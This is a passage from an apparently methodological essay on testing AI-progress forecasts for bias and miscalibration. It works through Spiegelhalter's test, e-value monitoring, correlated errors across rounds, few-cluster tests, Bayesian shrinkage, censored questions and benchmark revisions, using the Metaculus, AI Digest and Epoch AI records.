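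The missing probabilities matter as much. If the community had given each event 90%, the tail probability would be 0.009 with two events and 0.08 with three. The choice of which events to count matters as much too. Another six events had probabilities between 25% and 75%, and two of those happened. Including all six raises the original bound from 0.10 to 0.20. An analyst with so few cases should list the doubtful resolutions and run the test both ways.

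### Spiegelhalter's test

Comparing the number of events that happened with the number expected shows whether forecasts were too high or too low overall, but not whether the probabilities were too extreme. A forecaster who gives 95% to each of ten events and 5% to each of ten others expects ten to happen in total. If seven of the first group and three of the second happen, the total matches the expected number even though the forecasts were badly overconfident.

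The biostatistician David Spiegelhalter proposed a test in 1986 that picks this up. It compares the Brier score with the score that the forecaster would expect if the stated probabilities were correct. With y equal to 1 if an event happens and 0 otherwise, the test statistic is:

z = Σ(y − p)(1 − 2p) / √[Σ(1 − 2p)² p(1 − p)]

The numerator of z is the gap between the actual and expected Brier scores, multiplied by the number of forecasts. If the forecasts are calibrated, z approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so values beyond ±1.96 are significant at the 5% level. A positive z means the forecasts scored worse than their own probabilities implied, which usually indicates overconfidence, while a negative z suggests underconfidence. The normal approximation is poor with only a handful of events, but an analyst can instead list every combination of outcomes and add up the probabilities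 of those at least as extreme as the observed one.

Pawel and Held give a case where this test and the count disagree. Traders in a prediction market bet on which of 21 social science experiments would give a significant result when repeated. Their prices implied 13.3 successes, and there were 13. Yet z was −2.0, with a P value of 0.044. The market had been too cautious. The experiments priced above roughly 0.55 all succeeded and the others all failed, so more extreme prices would have been justified. (Because the prices separated the two groups perfectly, Pawel and Held could not estimate a calibration slope.)

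Spiegelhalter's z can also miss a bias that the count of events detects, as in the Metaculus review. The community's Brier score on yes-or-no questions was 0.2027, close to the 0.2032 expected if the same probabilities were perfectly calibrated, so z must have been very close to zero. The count of events, however, had a tail probability of 0.025. The results differ because z weights each forecast by 1 − 2p, which is positive below 50% and negative above it. A tendency to put every probability too high therefore raises the score in one group and lowers it in the other. A forecast of exactly 50% has no weight. For the three OpenAI questions, z is only 0.38 even though every event happened.

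The Poisson-binomial count is therefore the better choice for testing bias in one direction, with Spiegelhalter's test as a check on overconfidence. Even for overconfidence, Spiegelhalter's test may not be the most powerful option. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) cites an experiment in which Spiegelhalter's test gave weaker evidence against deliberately spoiled probabilities than the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which groups the forecasts and compares expected with actual counts in each group.

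### Reliability diagrams and Brier decompositions

Forecasting platforms often display reliability diagrams, which sort forecasts into bins, such as 60–70%, and plot the share of events in each bin that happened. A calibrated forecaster's points should lie near the diagonal. But if a bin holds only five forecasts of 70%, the observed share has a standard error of about 20 percentage points, so almost any share would be compatible with good calibration.

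Calibration plots based on few outcomes can be misleading even when the probabilities are exactly right. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) took a model that predicts which hospital patients with covid-19 will deteriorate, and simulated outcomes assuming its probabilities were correct. They drew 100 calibration curves, each from 100 simulated patients. Where the model predicted a 90% risk, the curves showed deterioration rates from about 60% to 100%. Riley and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that calibration curves need at least 200 events and 200 non-events, though they caution that the right number depends on how the predictions are distributed. The Metaculus review had 11 events and 30 non-events.

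The choice of bins can also change how well calibrated the forecasts appear. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) shows this with rain forecasts for Niamey in Niger, plotted in 9, 10 and 11 bins, and recommends fitting a curve that never falls instead. This removes the arbitrary choice of bins but adds no information, as the survey's four benchmarks showed.

Gneiting and Resin's split into miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty has an older counterpart for the Brier score, in which the first two terms are called reliability and resolution. Chance alone inflates the estimate of reliability. The events in the three OpenAI forecasts all happened, so if each forecast has its own bin, the actual frequency in every bin is 100%. The entire Brier score of 0.26 then counts as miscalibration, as would the entire score of any three forecasts whose events all happened.

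Adding forecasts reduces the error slowly. With 40 forecasts spread evenly over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would on average show a reliability term of about 0.04 instead of zero. Siegert (2018), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, simulated a forecaster that gave correct probabilities except for an average of one event in six, when it claimed certainty about something with a 55% chance. That serious fault produced a true reliability term of only 0.034, less than the perfectly calibrated forecaster would show on average with 40 forecasts. Even with 250 forecasts, the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.012. Corrections for this inflation in the reliability term exist, but they are imperfect and can produce impossible negative values.

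### Checking the record as questions resolve

AI questions resolve one at a time, and people check the record whenever something dramatic happens. Ordinary P values assume that the analyst fixed the number of cases in advance. Someone who tests after each new outcome and stops at the first significant result has many chances of a false alarm. According to *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, two looks at the accumulating data raise the false-alarm rate of a standard test at the 5% level to 8%, five looks raise it to 14% and twenty raise it to 25%. A false alarm is certain if the number of looks is unlimited.

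Repeated testing also makes the coverage test more likely to reject calibrated forecasts. With ten 80% intervals, the chance of at least one false rejection is 3.3% if the analyst applies the 5% test once, after all ten outcomes are known, and 8.1% if the analyst applies it after every outcome.

Tests based on e-values allow this kind of monitoring. An e-value is a number that cannot be negative and that averages at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true. One can think of it as the payout on a one-dollar bet against the forecaster, at odds that are fair if the forecaster is calibrated. To test 80% intervals against the suspicion that they cover only 50%, the bet could pay as follows:

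- on a miss: 0.5/0.2 = 2.5
- on a hit: 0.5/0.8 = 0.625

If the intervals are calibrated, the average payout is 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 1, so the bettor gains nothing on average. The bettor stakes all the capital on each new outcome, so the payouts multiply. A theorem published by Jean Ville in 1939 implies that, if the intervals are calibrated, the capital has at most a 1/20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. The analyst can therefore check the capital after every question and reject calibration at the 5% level as soon as it reaches that threshold.

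After four misses in a row, $1 grows to $39, which is enough to reject. Four misses and a hit leave $24, which is also enough. Five misses in ten intervals leave only $9.30, although the ordinary test, planned for exactly ten outcomes, would have rejected. If true coverage is 50%, the betting test rejects within ten outcomes about 45% of the time, compared with 62% for the ordinary test. The betting test has less power because it allows testing to stop early or continue past ten outcomes. *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test* (Henzi, Puke and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar loss for an e-value version of the Hosmer-Lemeshow test.

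The same idea works for PIT values. If the bettor suspects that forecasters expect too little, each dollar bet could pay out twice the PIT value, which averages $1 when PIT values are uniform. The five outcomes in the earlier example, at the 70th to 90th percentiles, would turn $1 into $10.30, which is suggestive but below the threshold.

The bettor must set the odds before seeing the outcome. Arnold and colleagues adapt the odds using earlier PIT values, and they place no bets on the first ten outcomes to keep the estimates stable. That makes sense for daily weather forecasts, but with only ten AI questions no bets would be placed, so an analyst would have to choose the suspected fault in advance. The method offers no protection if the analyst chooses it after studying the record.

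Monitoring can also reveal faults that a single test at the end would miss. If forecasts are too low in one period and too high in the next, the full set of PIT values can still look uniform. In *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026) found that calibration failures came in distinct episodes, such as the surge in euro-area inflation after the pandemic, and that full-sample tests often missed them.

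Simple multiplication fails when forecast periods overlap. If people make two-year forecasts every year, the second bet begins while the first is still open, and news about one affects the other. Grob and colleagues describe a remedy from Arnold and colleagues, which separates the forecasts into streams so that no two forecasts in the same stream overlap, multiplies within each stream, and averages the streams' highest values so far. For two streams, the threshold for rejection rises from 20 to about 38.

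Many AI questions resolve on the same day, at the end of a year. The average of several e-values is still an e-value, however closely the outcomes are linked, so the analyst can average the payouts within a year and multiply only across years. Evidence builds slowly this way. If all ten 80% intervals missed in one year, the capital would grow to only $2.50, and it would take four such years in a row to pass $20.

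## Counting independent cases when outcomes share a cause

Ten missed forecasts in a single year are weak evidence of systematic bias if one event could have caused them all. The evidence gets weaker as the correlation between the errors increases. An analyst who can estimate that correlation can calculate how many independent questions would provide the same information.

### The effective number of cases

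Suppose that n forecast errors all have variance σ² and that any two of them have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they move in lockstep. The average of n independent errors would have variance σ²/n. Correlation adds a covariance for every pair, so the variance becomes:

variance of the average error = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, call the term in brackets the Moulton factor. Dividing n by it gives the number of independent errors whose average would be equally precise:

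effective number of cases = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

As n grows, this number approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

| Correlation ρ | 4 questions | 10 questions | 38 questions | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 8.1 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

At a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the 38 resolved questions from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament would provide about as much information as two independent cases, and the last 28 would add only about an eighth of a case to the first ten. A correlation that high is more plausible for a set of AI benchmarks than for the whole tournament, since errors about hydrogen prices probably have little to do with errors about AI. When the correlation differs from pair to pair, the average over all pairs can be used as ρ, provided the variances are equal.

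Nobody knows the right value of ρ for AI forecasts. ρ is the correlation between forecast errors, so the correlation between benchmark scores is not a substitute for it. Benchmark scores are highly correlated because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, but two scores that climb together every year would have unrelated errors if forecasters had fully anticipated the climb. Errors can also be correlated when the underlying abilities are not, for example if one organisation runs most of the evaluations and its mistakes affect several outcomes.

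### Separating bias from the shock of the year

The correlation has a simple source if the questions in a round share a surprise. Each error then has three parts:

error = bias + round shock + question noise

The bias is the same in every round. The round shock is the same for every question in a round, but it changes between rounds and averages zero in the long run. The noise is specific to each question. If the shocks have variance τ² and the noise has variance ω², the correlation between two errors in the same round is τ²/(τ² + ω²).

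Averaging the errors in one round gives the sum of the bias, the shock and the average noise. Adding questions reduces only the noise. With a thousand questions, an analyst would know the bias plus the shock almost exactly, but could not tell how much each contributed. A bias of 10 points in an ordinary year produces the same data as no bias in a year with a 10-point shock. The analyst needs more rounds to separate the two, because only the shock changes from round to round.

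If there are R rounds with m questions each, and the shocks are independent, the estimated bias has this variance:

variance of the estimated bias = τ²/R + ω²/(Rm)

The first term falls only when the number of rounds rises. If shocks and noise each have a standard deviation of 12 points, ρ is 0.5. The noise figure is close to the scatter of the AI Digest survey's four percentage-scale benchmarks, while the shock figure is an assumption.

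| Rounds | Questions per round | Total questions | Standard error of the estimated bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 13.4 points |
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 12.1 points |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 12.0 points |
| 4 | 10 | 40 | 6.3 points |
| 10 | 4 | 40 | 4.2 points |

The usual standard error leaves out the effect of a shared shock because it is calculated from the scatter between questions, which doesn't change when a shock lifts every outcome equally. With 40 questions in one round, the usual formula gives a standard error of 1.9 points, but the true figure is 12.1. Adding questions to a single round therefore makes false alarms more likely. A t-test at the 5% level would wrongly find bias in an unbiased forecaster about 25% of the time with four questions and about 75% of the time with forty.

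With the same assumptions, an analyst would need about 16 rounds of four questions for an 80% chance of detecting a bias of 10 points, and 14 rounds even with unlimited questions in each. At one round a year, both AI and the people forecasting it will have changed a great deal before the test is finished.

A single round is more useful for comparing questions with one another. If a shock moves two outcomes by the same amount, it cancels out of the difference between their errors. The survey's respondents underestimated Cybench by 20 points and overestimated SWE-bench Verified by 7.1, and a generally fast year cannot explain that 27-point gap. (Question noise can, since each benchmark supplies just one outcome.)

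Comparing groups of forecasters doesn't remove the shared shock in the same way. Epoch AI compared the benchmark forecasts of respondents who expected machines to surpass human workers at every task by 2030 with those of respondents who expected this later. The second group was slightly more accurate, but a t-test on the two groups' accuracy scores gave a P value of 0.39. Even a tiny P value would have shown only which group's forecasts better fit 2025. The first group tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, so faster AI progress that year would have favoured it.

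### What 906 intervals say about coverage

The survey's 80% intervals raise the same problem within each outcome, since many respondents gave intervals for the same one. Epoch AI reports how many of the valid intervals contained the outcome on each of seven questions. The last column below shows how many standard errors the share for each question lies from 80% if every respondent counts as an independent case.

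| Question | Valid intervals | Coverage | z if respondents were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% | +2.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% | +2.1 |
| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% | −2.9 |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% | +1.6 |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% | −1.0 |
| Lab revenue | 111 | 57.7% | −5.9 |
| Public concern | 111 | 73.0% | −1.8 |

By this calculation, four of the seven results are significant at the 5% level, and they contradict each other. The intervals were too wide on RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified and too narrow on Cybench and revenue. The revenue result has a P value below one in a hundred million, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because all 111 intervals were compared with the same outcome.

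Pooling all 906 intervals hides the contradiction. About 702 of them, or 77.5%, contained the outcome, which gives a z of −1.9 and a P value of 0.06. An analyst might report this as borderline evidence of overconfidence.

It is better to treat each question's coverage as one observation. The seven percentages average 76.7% with a standard deviation of 10.9 points, so the standard error is 4.1 points. The t statistic is −0.8 (P = 0.45), and the 95% confidence interval for average coverage is about 67% to 87%. The six questions other than revenue average 79.8%, so nearly all of the shortfall comes from revenue.

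The gap between the two analyses shows how much a weak correlation can reduce the effective sample size when the group is large. The spread of the seven percentages implies a correlation of only about 0.06 between two respondents' hits and misses on the same question. But with around 130 respondents per question, the 906 intervals estimate average coverage only as precisely as about 106 independent ones would.

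One of the seven numbers, the published coverage for OSWorld, may also be out of date, because it may have been calculated from the outcome that Epoch AI later corrected. If the correction lowered that coverage to 70%, for instance, the t statistic would be −1.4 and the P value 0.20.

Treating each question as a separate case still ignores that they all share the year 2025. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster's errors are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.5 within a year. The forecaster's 80% intervals have to be wide enough to allow for fast and slow years. They would contain about 93% of outcomes in a year with no shared shock, but only about 43% in a year with a shared shock of two standard deviations. Coverage in a single year can therefore be far from 80% even when the intervals are well calibrated.

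### Testing with a few rounds

Once there are several forecasting rounds, an analyst can test for bias without knowing ρ by treating each round as a cluster, or group of linked observations. Economists have developed tests for data with few clusters.

Ibragimov and Müller's *t−statistic based correlation and heterogeneity robust inference* describes the simplest test. The analyst averages the errors within each round and then runs an ordinary t-test on those averages, where the degrees of freedom are the number of rounds minus one. Financial economists have long used a similar method, following Fama and MacBeth (1973), in which they estimate a regression separately for each year and test the yearly estimates.

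The test assumes that the round averages are independent and roughly normal, but their variances can differ. This suits forecasting records, because a round with three questions is noisier than one with thirty. Ibragimov and Müller rely on Bakirov and Székely's theorem that unequal variances cannot raise the false-alarm rate above the intended level when that level is 8.3% or lower. Unequal variances can, however, bring the rate well below the intended level, which reduces the test's power. In Ibragimov and Müller's calculations, a 5% test with 16 clusters still had a false-alarm rate of about 4% or more, but with four clusters the rate could be much lower.

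Normality is harder to justify. Ibragimov and Müller defend the assumption on the grounds that averages of many independent quantities tend towards a normal distribution. But averaging over the questions in a round doesn't bring a quantity they all share any closer to normal. MacKinnon and colleagues point out that the argument fails even for the simplest model of a common shock. Ibragimov and Müller acknowledge that very strong correlation within groups weakens their argument, and they suggest sign or rank tests for such cases.

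In the earlier example, an unbiased forecaster faces fast and slow years. Half the time, the first two rounds have almost identical average errors, so the estimated standard error is tiny and the t-test gives a false positive for bias. The table shows how often this happens as rounds accumulate, along with the smallest P value a sign-flip test can produce.

| Rounds | t needed for significance at 5% | False alarms from the t-test with fast and slow years | Smallest two-sided P from a sign-flip test |
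|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.7 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 25% | 0.25 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 12.5% | 0.125 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 6.3% | 0.063 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 3.1% | 0.031 |
| 7 | 2.4 | 12.5% | 0.016 |

The t-test's rate jumps at seven rounds because a six-to-one split is then also enough for significance. The t-test has no smallest possible P value, so it can give a significant result after two rounds, but the evidence then comes mostly from the assumption of normality.

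Sign-flipping avoids that assumption. *Randomization Tests under an Approximate Symmetry Assumption* (Canay, Romano and Shaikh, 2016) applies it to data with few clusters. If the forecaster has no bias and each round's average error is equally likely to be +x or −x, every way of assigning plus and minus signs to the averages is equally probable. The analyst calculates the test statistic for every assignment, and the P value is the share of these statistics that are at least as extreme as the actual one.

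With q rounds there are 2^q assignments, so the two-sided P value cannot fall below 2/2^q. This minimum is 0.016 for seven rounds and 0.0625 for five, so five rounds cannot reach the 5% level however large the errors are, as with the sign test.

The survey can illustrate how the test works, although its questions all come from one round. Of the 16 ways to assign signs to the four benchmark errors, six give an average at least 6.6 points from zero, so the P value is 0.375. The t-test gave 0.36. For the seven coverage percentages, 62 of the 128 assignments are at least as extreme as the actual one, so the P value is 0.48.

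Canay and colleagues compared the sign-flip test with the t-test on eight simulated clusters with normally distributed errors, varying how noisy half the clusters were relative to the rest. The sign-flip test's false-alarm rate stayed at 5% throughout, while the t-test's could fall well below that. The sign-flip test was better at detecting small effects when the variances differed greatly, but the t-test had a slight advantage when they were equal.

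Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh (2024), in *Randomization Inference*, stress that the exact guarantee holds only if flipping signs leaves the distribution of the data unchanged under the hypothesis being tested. Moderate departures from this symmetry do little harm when there are many clusters. *Asymptotic Validity and Finite-Sample Properties of Approximate Randomization Tests* (2019) also notes that the test needs symmetry when the number of clusters is small and fixed.

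AI progress could easily break this condition. Suppose one year in five brings a breakthrough that leaves the average score 32 points above an unbiased forecast, while in each of the other four years it ends 8 points below. The errors average zero in the long run, but six years in a row will pass without a breakthrough 26% of the time. The sign-flip test will then give a P value of 0.031, wrongly indicating that the forecasts are too high. Coverage percentages are also lopsided, because they can exceed 80% by at most 20 points but fall short by as much as 80.

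The wild cluster bootstrap, which Cameron, Gelbach and Miller introduced in 2008, can handle more complicated questions, such as whether the slope differs from 1. The analyst fits the regression with the hypothesis imposed, here a slope of 1, and keeps the residuals. To simulate a dataset, the analyst flips a coin for each cluster, reverses the signs of all that cluster's residuals if the coin lands tails, and adds the residuals back to the fitted values. Repeating the regression on many simulated datasets shows how large the test statistic tends to be when the hypothesis is true.

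If the only hypothesis is zero bias, the residuals are the errors, and this procedure amounts to the sign-flip test. It has the same limit of 2^q possible datasets, or 32 for five rounds. Software can obscure this limit. The formula in MacKinnon and colleagues counts only simulated statistics strictly larger than the observed one. If five equally large rounds all had errors in the same direction, calculating the P value from all 32 datasets would give zero, although an unbiased forecaster with symmetric errors would produce that pattern one time in sixteen.

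Webb proposed replacing the coin with a six-valued random multiplier, which raises the number of possible datasets for five rounds to 7,776. This makes the P values finer, but there are still only five rounds of evidence. The theory behind the bootstrap is also weakest when clusters are few. MacKinnon and colleagues report that the bootstrap can be exact with few large clusters, but only if the clusters have very similar explanatory variables and the dependence within them is limited, and a common shock violates the second condition.

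They also warn against the more familiar cluster-robust standard errors, which many statistical packages offer. No fixed number of clusters is always enough, although some researchers treat 42 or 50 as sufficient. In one simulation that MacKinnon and colleagues describe, half of all observations fell in a single cluster, and a test at the 5% level rejected a true hypothesis almost 50% of the time even with 201 clusters. A forecasting record that combines one large tournament with a handful of small surveys would have the same imbalance. Averaging within each round before testing gives the tournament the same weight as each survey.

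An analyst may still want to know whether rounds are the right clusters, since treating each question as a cluster would give many more. Ibragimov and Müller's later paper, *Inference with few heterogeneous clusters*, develops a test of whether a finer division of the data is justified. The test starts from the hypothesis that the finer division is correct, so with few rounds, a failure to reject it would be weak support for counting questions. Rounds can also be too fine a division. Forecasts made in 2024 and 2025 about the end of 2027 share most of the same surprises, so they belong in one cluster.

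### Estimating the bias instead of testing it

With one or two rounds, a significance test can only show that the evidence is insufficient. A Bayesian analysis instead estimates how large the bias probably is. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the biases the analyst considers plausible before seeing the errors.

Suppose the prior is normal with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. This makes a bias beyond 20 points in either direction unlikely. If the errors are also normal, the estimate is:

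estimated bias = k × average error

k = prior variance / (prior variance + variance of the average error)

Since k is always below 1, this shrinks the average error towards zero. Shrinkage is stronger when the average error is less reliable.

If the four benchmark errors are independent, their average of 6.6 points has a standard error of 6.0. Then k is 0.73, the estimated bias is 4.8 points, and the probability that the bias is positive is 82%.

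At a correlation of 0.5, the probability falls to 61%. Because the four errors all come from one round, their variance of 146 (a standard deviation of 12.1 points) reflects only question noise. A correlation of 0.5 means that the shocks also have a variance of 146, so the average error has a variance of 146 + 146/4, or 182.5. That makes k 0.35 and the estimated bias 2.3 points. An analyst who divided 146 by the effective number of cases, 1.6, would get 69%, because that calculation leaves out part of the shock.

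The result also depends on the prior:

| Standard deviation of the prior | Probability of positive bias, independent errors | Probability of positive bias, ρ = 0.5 | Estimated bias, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 76% | 57% | 0.8 points |
| 10 points | 82% | 61% | 2.3 points |
| 20 points | 85% | 66% | 4.5 points |

The assumed correlation between outcomes affects the probability of a positive bias more than the width of the prior does, but the prior strongly affects the estimated size of the bias.

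Moving the centre of the prior has a larger effect. Someone who suspected that forecasters underestimate progress might centre a prior with a 10-point standard deviation on +5. At a correlation of 0.5, the survey would raise their probability of a positive bias from 69% to about 75%. Someone who suspected that forecasters overestimate progress and centred an equally wide prior on −5 would go from 31% to 45%, so the two would still disagree about the direction of the bias.

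More questions from 2025 would not separate the bias from the shock shared by that year's outcomes. With unlimited questions in one round, the analyst would know the sum of the two exactly, but could only divide it in proportion to their assumed variances. With a standard deviation of 10 points for the bias and 12 for the shock, the analyst would attribute 41% of the sum to the bias. That share comes entirely from assumptions, because one round contains no information about how much shocks vary.

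The probabilities above are somewhat overconfident because they were calculated as if the noise variance were known, when it was estimated from four errors. Accounting for uncertainty in both the variance and ρ would widen the distribution of possible biases further. An analyst should therefore report results for several priors and several correlations.

### When a correction improves the next forecast

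The practical reason to estimate a bias is to correct future forecasts. A correction reduces expected squared error only if it has the right sign and is less than twice the true bias. Otherwise it makes the forecasts worse.

The simplest correction adds the whole of last year's average error to next year's forecasts. But that average contains last year's shock, which will not return. Suppose that biases vary as in the prior with a 10-point standard deviation, and that the correlation within a round is 0.5. The typical (root mean square) size of the next round's average error would then be:

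| Correction | Share of last round's average error added | Typical size of next round's average error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 16.8 points |
| Full | 100% | 19.1 points |
| Shrunk as if errors were independent | 73% | 17.0 points |
| Shrunk for a correlation of 0.5 | 35% | 15.7 points |

The full correction makes the forecasts worse than leaving them alone, and the Bayesian correction that assumes independence makes them very slightly worse. Only the correction that allows for the shared shock improves them. The improvement is small, about one point off the typical error, because most of next year's error will come from surprises that nobody can correct for in advance.

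These are averages over many possible biases. For any one group of forecasters, the full correction helps on average only if their true bias is larger than the standard error of the estimate, which is 13.5 points here. The 35% correction helps on average if the bias is larger than about 6.3 points. If the forecasters are unbiased, every correction does harm, though smaller corrections do less harm.

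Further rounds would justify a larger correction. Under the same assumptions, it would take five rounds to justify giving the average error the 73% weight that it gets after one round in the calculation that assumes independence.

Correcting forecasts for past bias assumes that the bias stays the same, but forecasters may adjust once they see their results. If respondents learn that they underestimated Cybench results, they may raise their next forecasts themselves, and an analyst who then applies a correction would be correcting the same error twice. An error can also change direction quickly, as it did for the FrontierMath forecasts after OpenAI announced o3. A correction based on the group that forecast before the announcement would have moved the later group's forecasts further from the outcome.

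A fixed correction in percentage points also fails near the maximum score. Adding 6.6 points to a forecast of 95% gives an impossible 101.6%, so the analyst would have to estimate the bias and correct for it on a scale such as log-odds.

It may be safer to widen the intervals. An analyst who considered only the scatter in the four benchmark errors would put an 80% interval of about ±15 points around the next forecast. Allowing for shocks as variable as the noise, and for the remaining uncertainty about the bias, widens this to about ±24 points. If the shocks turn out smaller than assumed, the interval will be wider than necessary, but widening it will not have moved the forecast in the wrong direction.

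## How unresolved dates, question choice and changing benchmarks imitate bias

A flaw in how an analyst collects or measures outcomes pushes every round in the same direction, so a longer record makes the false bias look more certain. A shock that moves a whole year's outcomes, by contrast, averages out over enough rounds.

### Counting only the events that have happened

Many AI questions ask when something will happen. If the event has not happened by the time of scoring, the question is censored, meaning the analyst knows only that the date lies in the future. The simplest approach, scoring the resolved questions and waiting for the rest, selects the questions where progress was fast.

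Suppose a forecaster gives dates for 100 events. Each has the same constant chance of happening at any moment, and half will happen within five years, so the forecaster correctly gives each a median of five years. After three years, about 34 events will have happened, all at least two years before the median forecast. A sign test on those 34 gives a P value of about one in nine billion, although the forecaster is unbiased.

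| Years since the forecasts | Events that have happened | Share of these that beat the median forecast | Median time these took |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 100% | 0.5 years |
| 3 | 34 | 100% | 1.3 years |
| 5 | 50 | 100% | 2.1 years |
| 10 | 75 | 67% | 3.4 years |
| 20 | 94 | 53% | 4.6 years |

The false bias fades only as the slow events arrive, and most AI forecasting records are too young for that. (This is why the 2021 Metaculus review did not take its six early resolutions out of seven at face value.)

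Yes-or-no questions with distant deadlines have the same problem. For each of the 100 events, the correct probability that it will happen within ten years is 75%. After three years, 34 questions have resolved, all to yes, because a question can't resolve to no before its deadline. At that point, a forecaster who said 75% for each event looks far too cautious.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, found this flaw in datasets for testing AI forecasters. One example is a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question had resolved by 2025, the answer had to be no. At least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and at least 10% in another gave away their answers like this. Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping only questions for which every possible answer could be verified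 at the time of scoring.

### Scoring the unresolved questions too

An analyst can avoid the problem by choosing one scoring date and asking what probability the forecaster gave to each event happening by then. In the example, the forecaster gave each event a 34% chance of happening within three years, so the expected number was 34, and 34 happened. The Poisson-binomial calculation then works as it does for any other set of probabilities. The analyst should fix the date in advance, because someone who decides to check the record after a recent breakthrough will choose a date just after a burst of events, which inflates the count.

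This requires forecasters to have stated more than a median. If they gave only a median, the analyst can keep the questions whose median date has passed, whether or not the event has happened, and check whether about half of the events happened by their median dates. This check is valid because it selects questions by forecast, not by outcome, but it discards all forecasts whose median dates are still in the future.

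Survival analysis, which statisticians developed for studies in which some patients are still alive at the end, makes use of every question. An unresolved question still carries information, namely that the event did not happen during the time observed. If the chance of the event is constant over time, then:

estimated rate = number of events / total time observed

The 34 resolved questions took a combined 47 years or so to resolve, and the 66 unresolved ones have been open for three years each, or 198 years in total. The resolution rate is therefore 34/245, or 0.139 a year, which implies a median time to resolution of 5.0 years and matches the forecast. Leaving out the unresolved questions would give a rate of 34/47 a year and a median of less than one year.

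A more general version can test forecasts of any shape, including forecasts made on different dates. For each question, let F be the probability that the forecaster gave to the event happening by the date it did happen, or by the scoring date if it has not. The expected number of events is then:

expected events = sum of −ln(1 − F) over all questions

If the forecasts are calibrated, the actual number of events differs from this sum only by chance. In the example, both are 34. If the events are independent, the variance of the difference is roughly equal to the sum, so the standard deviation here is about 5.8 events. The standard deviation would be larger if a fast year brought many events forward together.

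Survival methods assume that the reason a question stops being observed is unrelated to when the event would have happened. That assumption fails when a platform cancels a question because people have lost interest in a stagnant benchmark.

### How questions get into the record, and drop out

People like to write forecasting questions about benchmarks that AI systems do badly on. This tends to make forecasters seem to underestimate AI progress, because low scores are partly due to bad luck or lack of effort, and neither is likely to last. Some benchmark makers even choose questions that models fail. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, excluded those that leading models could already answer.

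In a made-up case, a model has an even chance of solving each of 200 problems in a pool of 1,000 and no chance of solving the others. It solves about 100 on a single attempt, and the benchmark's makers throw those out, so it starts with a score of 0% on the remaining 900. But about 100 of those are problems it failed by bad luck, and it will solve about 50 of them on a second attempt. Its score rises to nearly 6% without any change in the model, and anyone who projected progress from 0% will have started too low.

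A forecaster who knows how the makers chose the problems can allow for this. Even then, a record of forecasts on hard benchmarks is evidence only about hard benchmarks, and the same forecasters may overestimate AI performance on easier ones.

Retiring benchmarks that AI systems have nearly maxed out pushes the apparent bias the other way if the organisers also drop the associated questions. Suppose ten unbiased forecasts produce five errors of +10 points and five of −10. If the organisers drop two fast-moving benchmarks with +10 errors because they no longer separate good models from better ones, the remaining eight errors average −2.5, and the forecasters appear to have expected too much progress. Dropping benchmarks that nobody has made progress on has the opposite effect.

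The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, and the median forecast was 40%. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, so the organisers could not resolve the question. The probability that all three remaining events would happen was 0.117. If OpenAI had kept persuasion in the framework without raising its rating, the probability of at least three events out of four would have been 0.28. If it had raised the rating, the probability of all four would have been 0.047, just below the conventional 0.05 threshold.

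Paleka and colleagues point out that people who write questions from old news are unlikely to ask about the later revenue of a company that has shut down, although zero would have been a valid answer. A record built from such questions therefore overrepresents surviving companies and makes earlier forecasts look too low. The AI Digest survey avoided this by naming its three companies in advance.

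Questions written from news reports also over-represent events that happened, since newspapers rarely report that nothing changed. Similarly, people remember the forecasts that a breakthrough proved too cautious, so a list of memorable misses selects cases by outcome and will make forecasters seem to underestimate progress.

Choosing forecasters by their results is no safer. Paleka and colleagues show that someone who treats an uncertain key event as certain can have a better chance of finishing first than someone who reports honest probabilities. They quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who said he had arranged his answers to maximise his chance of winning. In an AI survey, the key event might be fast AI progress that year. If it happens, people who assumed it would will fill the top of the leaderboard, whether or not their method has any lasting advantage.

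### Benchmarks that change before the question resolves

The AI Digest survey gave respondents a start value of 24.5% for OSWorld. In July 2025, halfway through the forecast period, the benchmark's creators replaced it with a new version under the same name. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how about ten people spent two months fixing about 300 reported problems. They mostly changed the evaluators, the scripts that check whether an AI system has completed a task. Some evaluators had rejected valid solutions, and others had stopped working because a website had changed. For example, speedtest.net had removed the export button that one task relied on.

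Repairs like these raise scores even if the AI systems stay the same, and Epoch AI warns that they can give "a spurious appearance of improved model capability over time". By Epoch AI's count, the team then changed roughly another 10% of the task instructions. About 10% of tasks depend on live websites, so they may become harder or impossible as those sites change.

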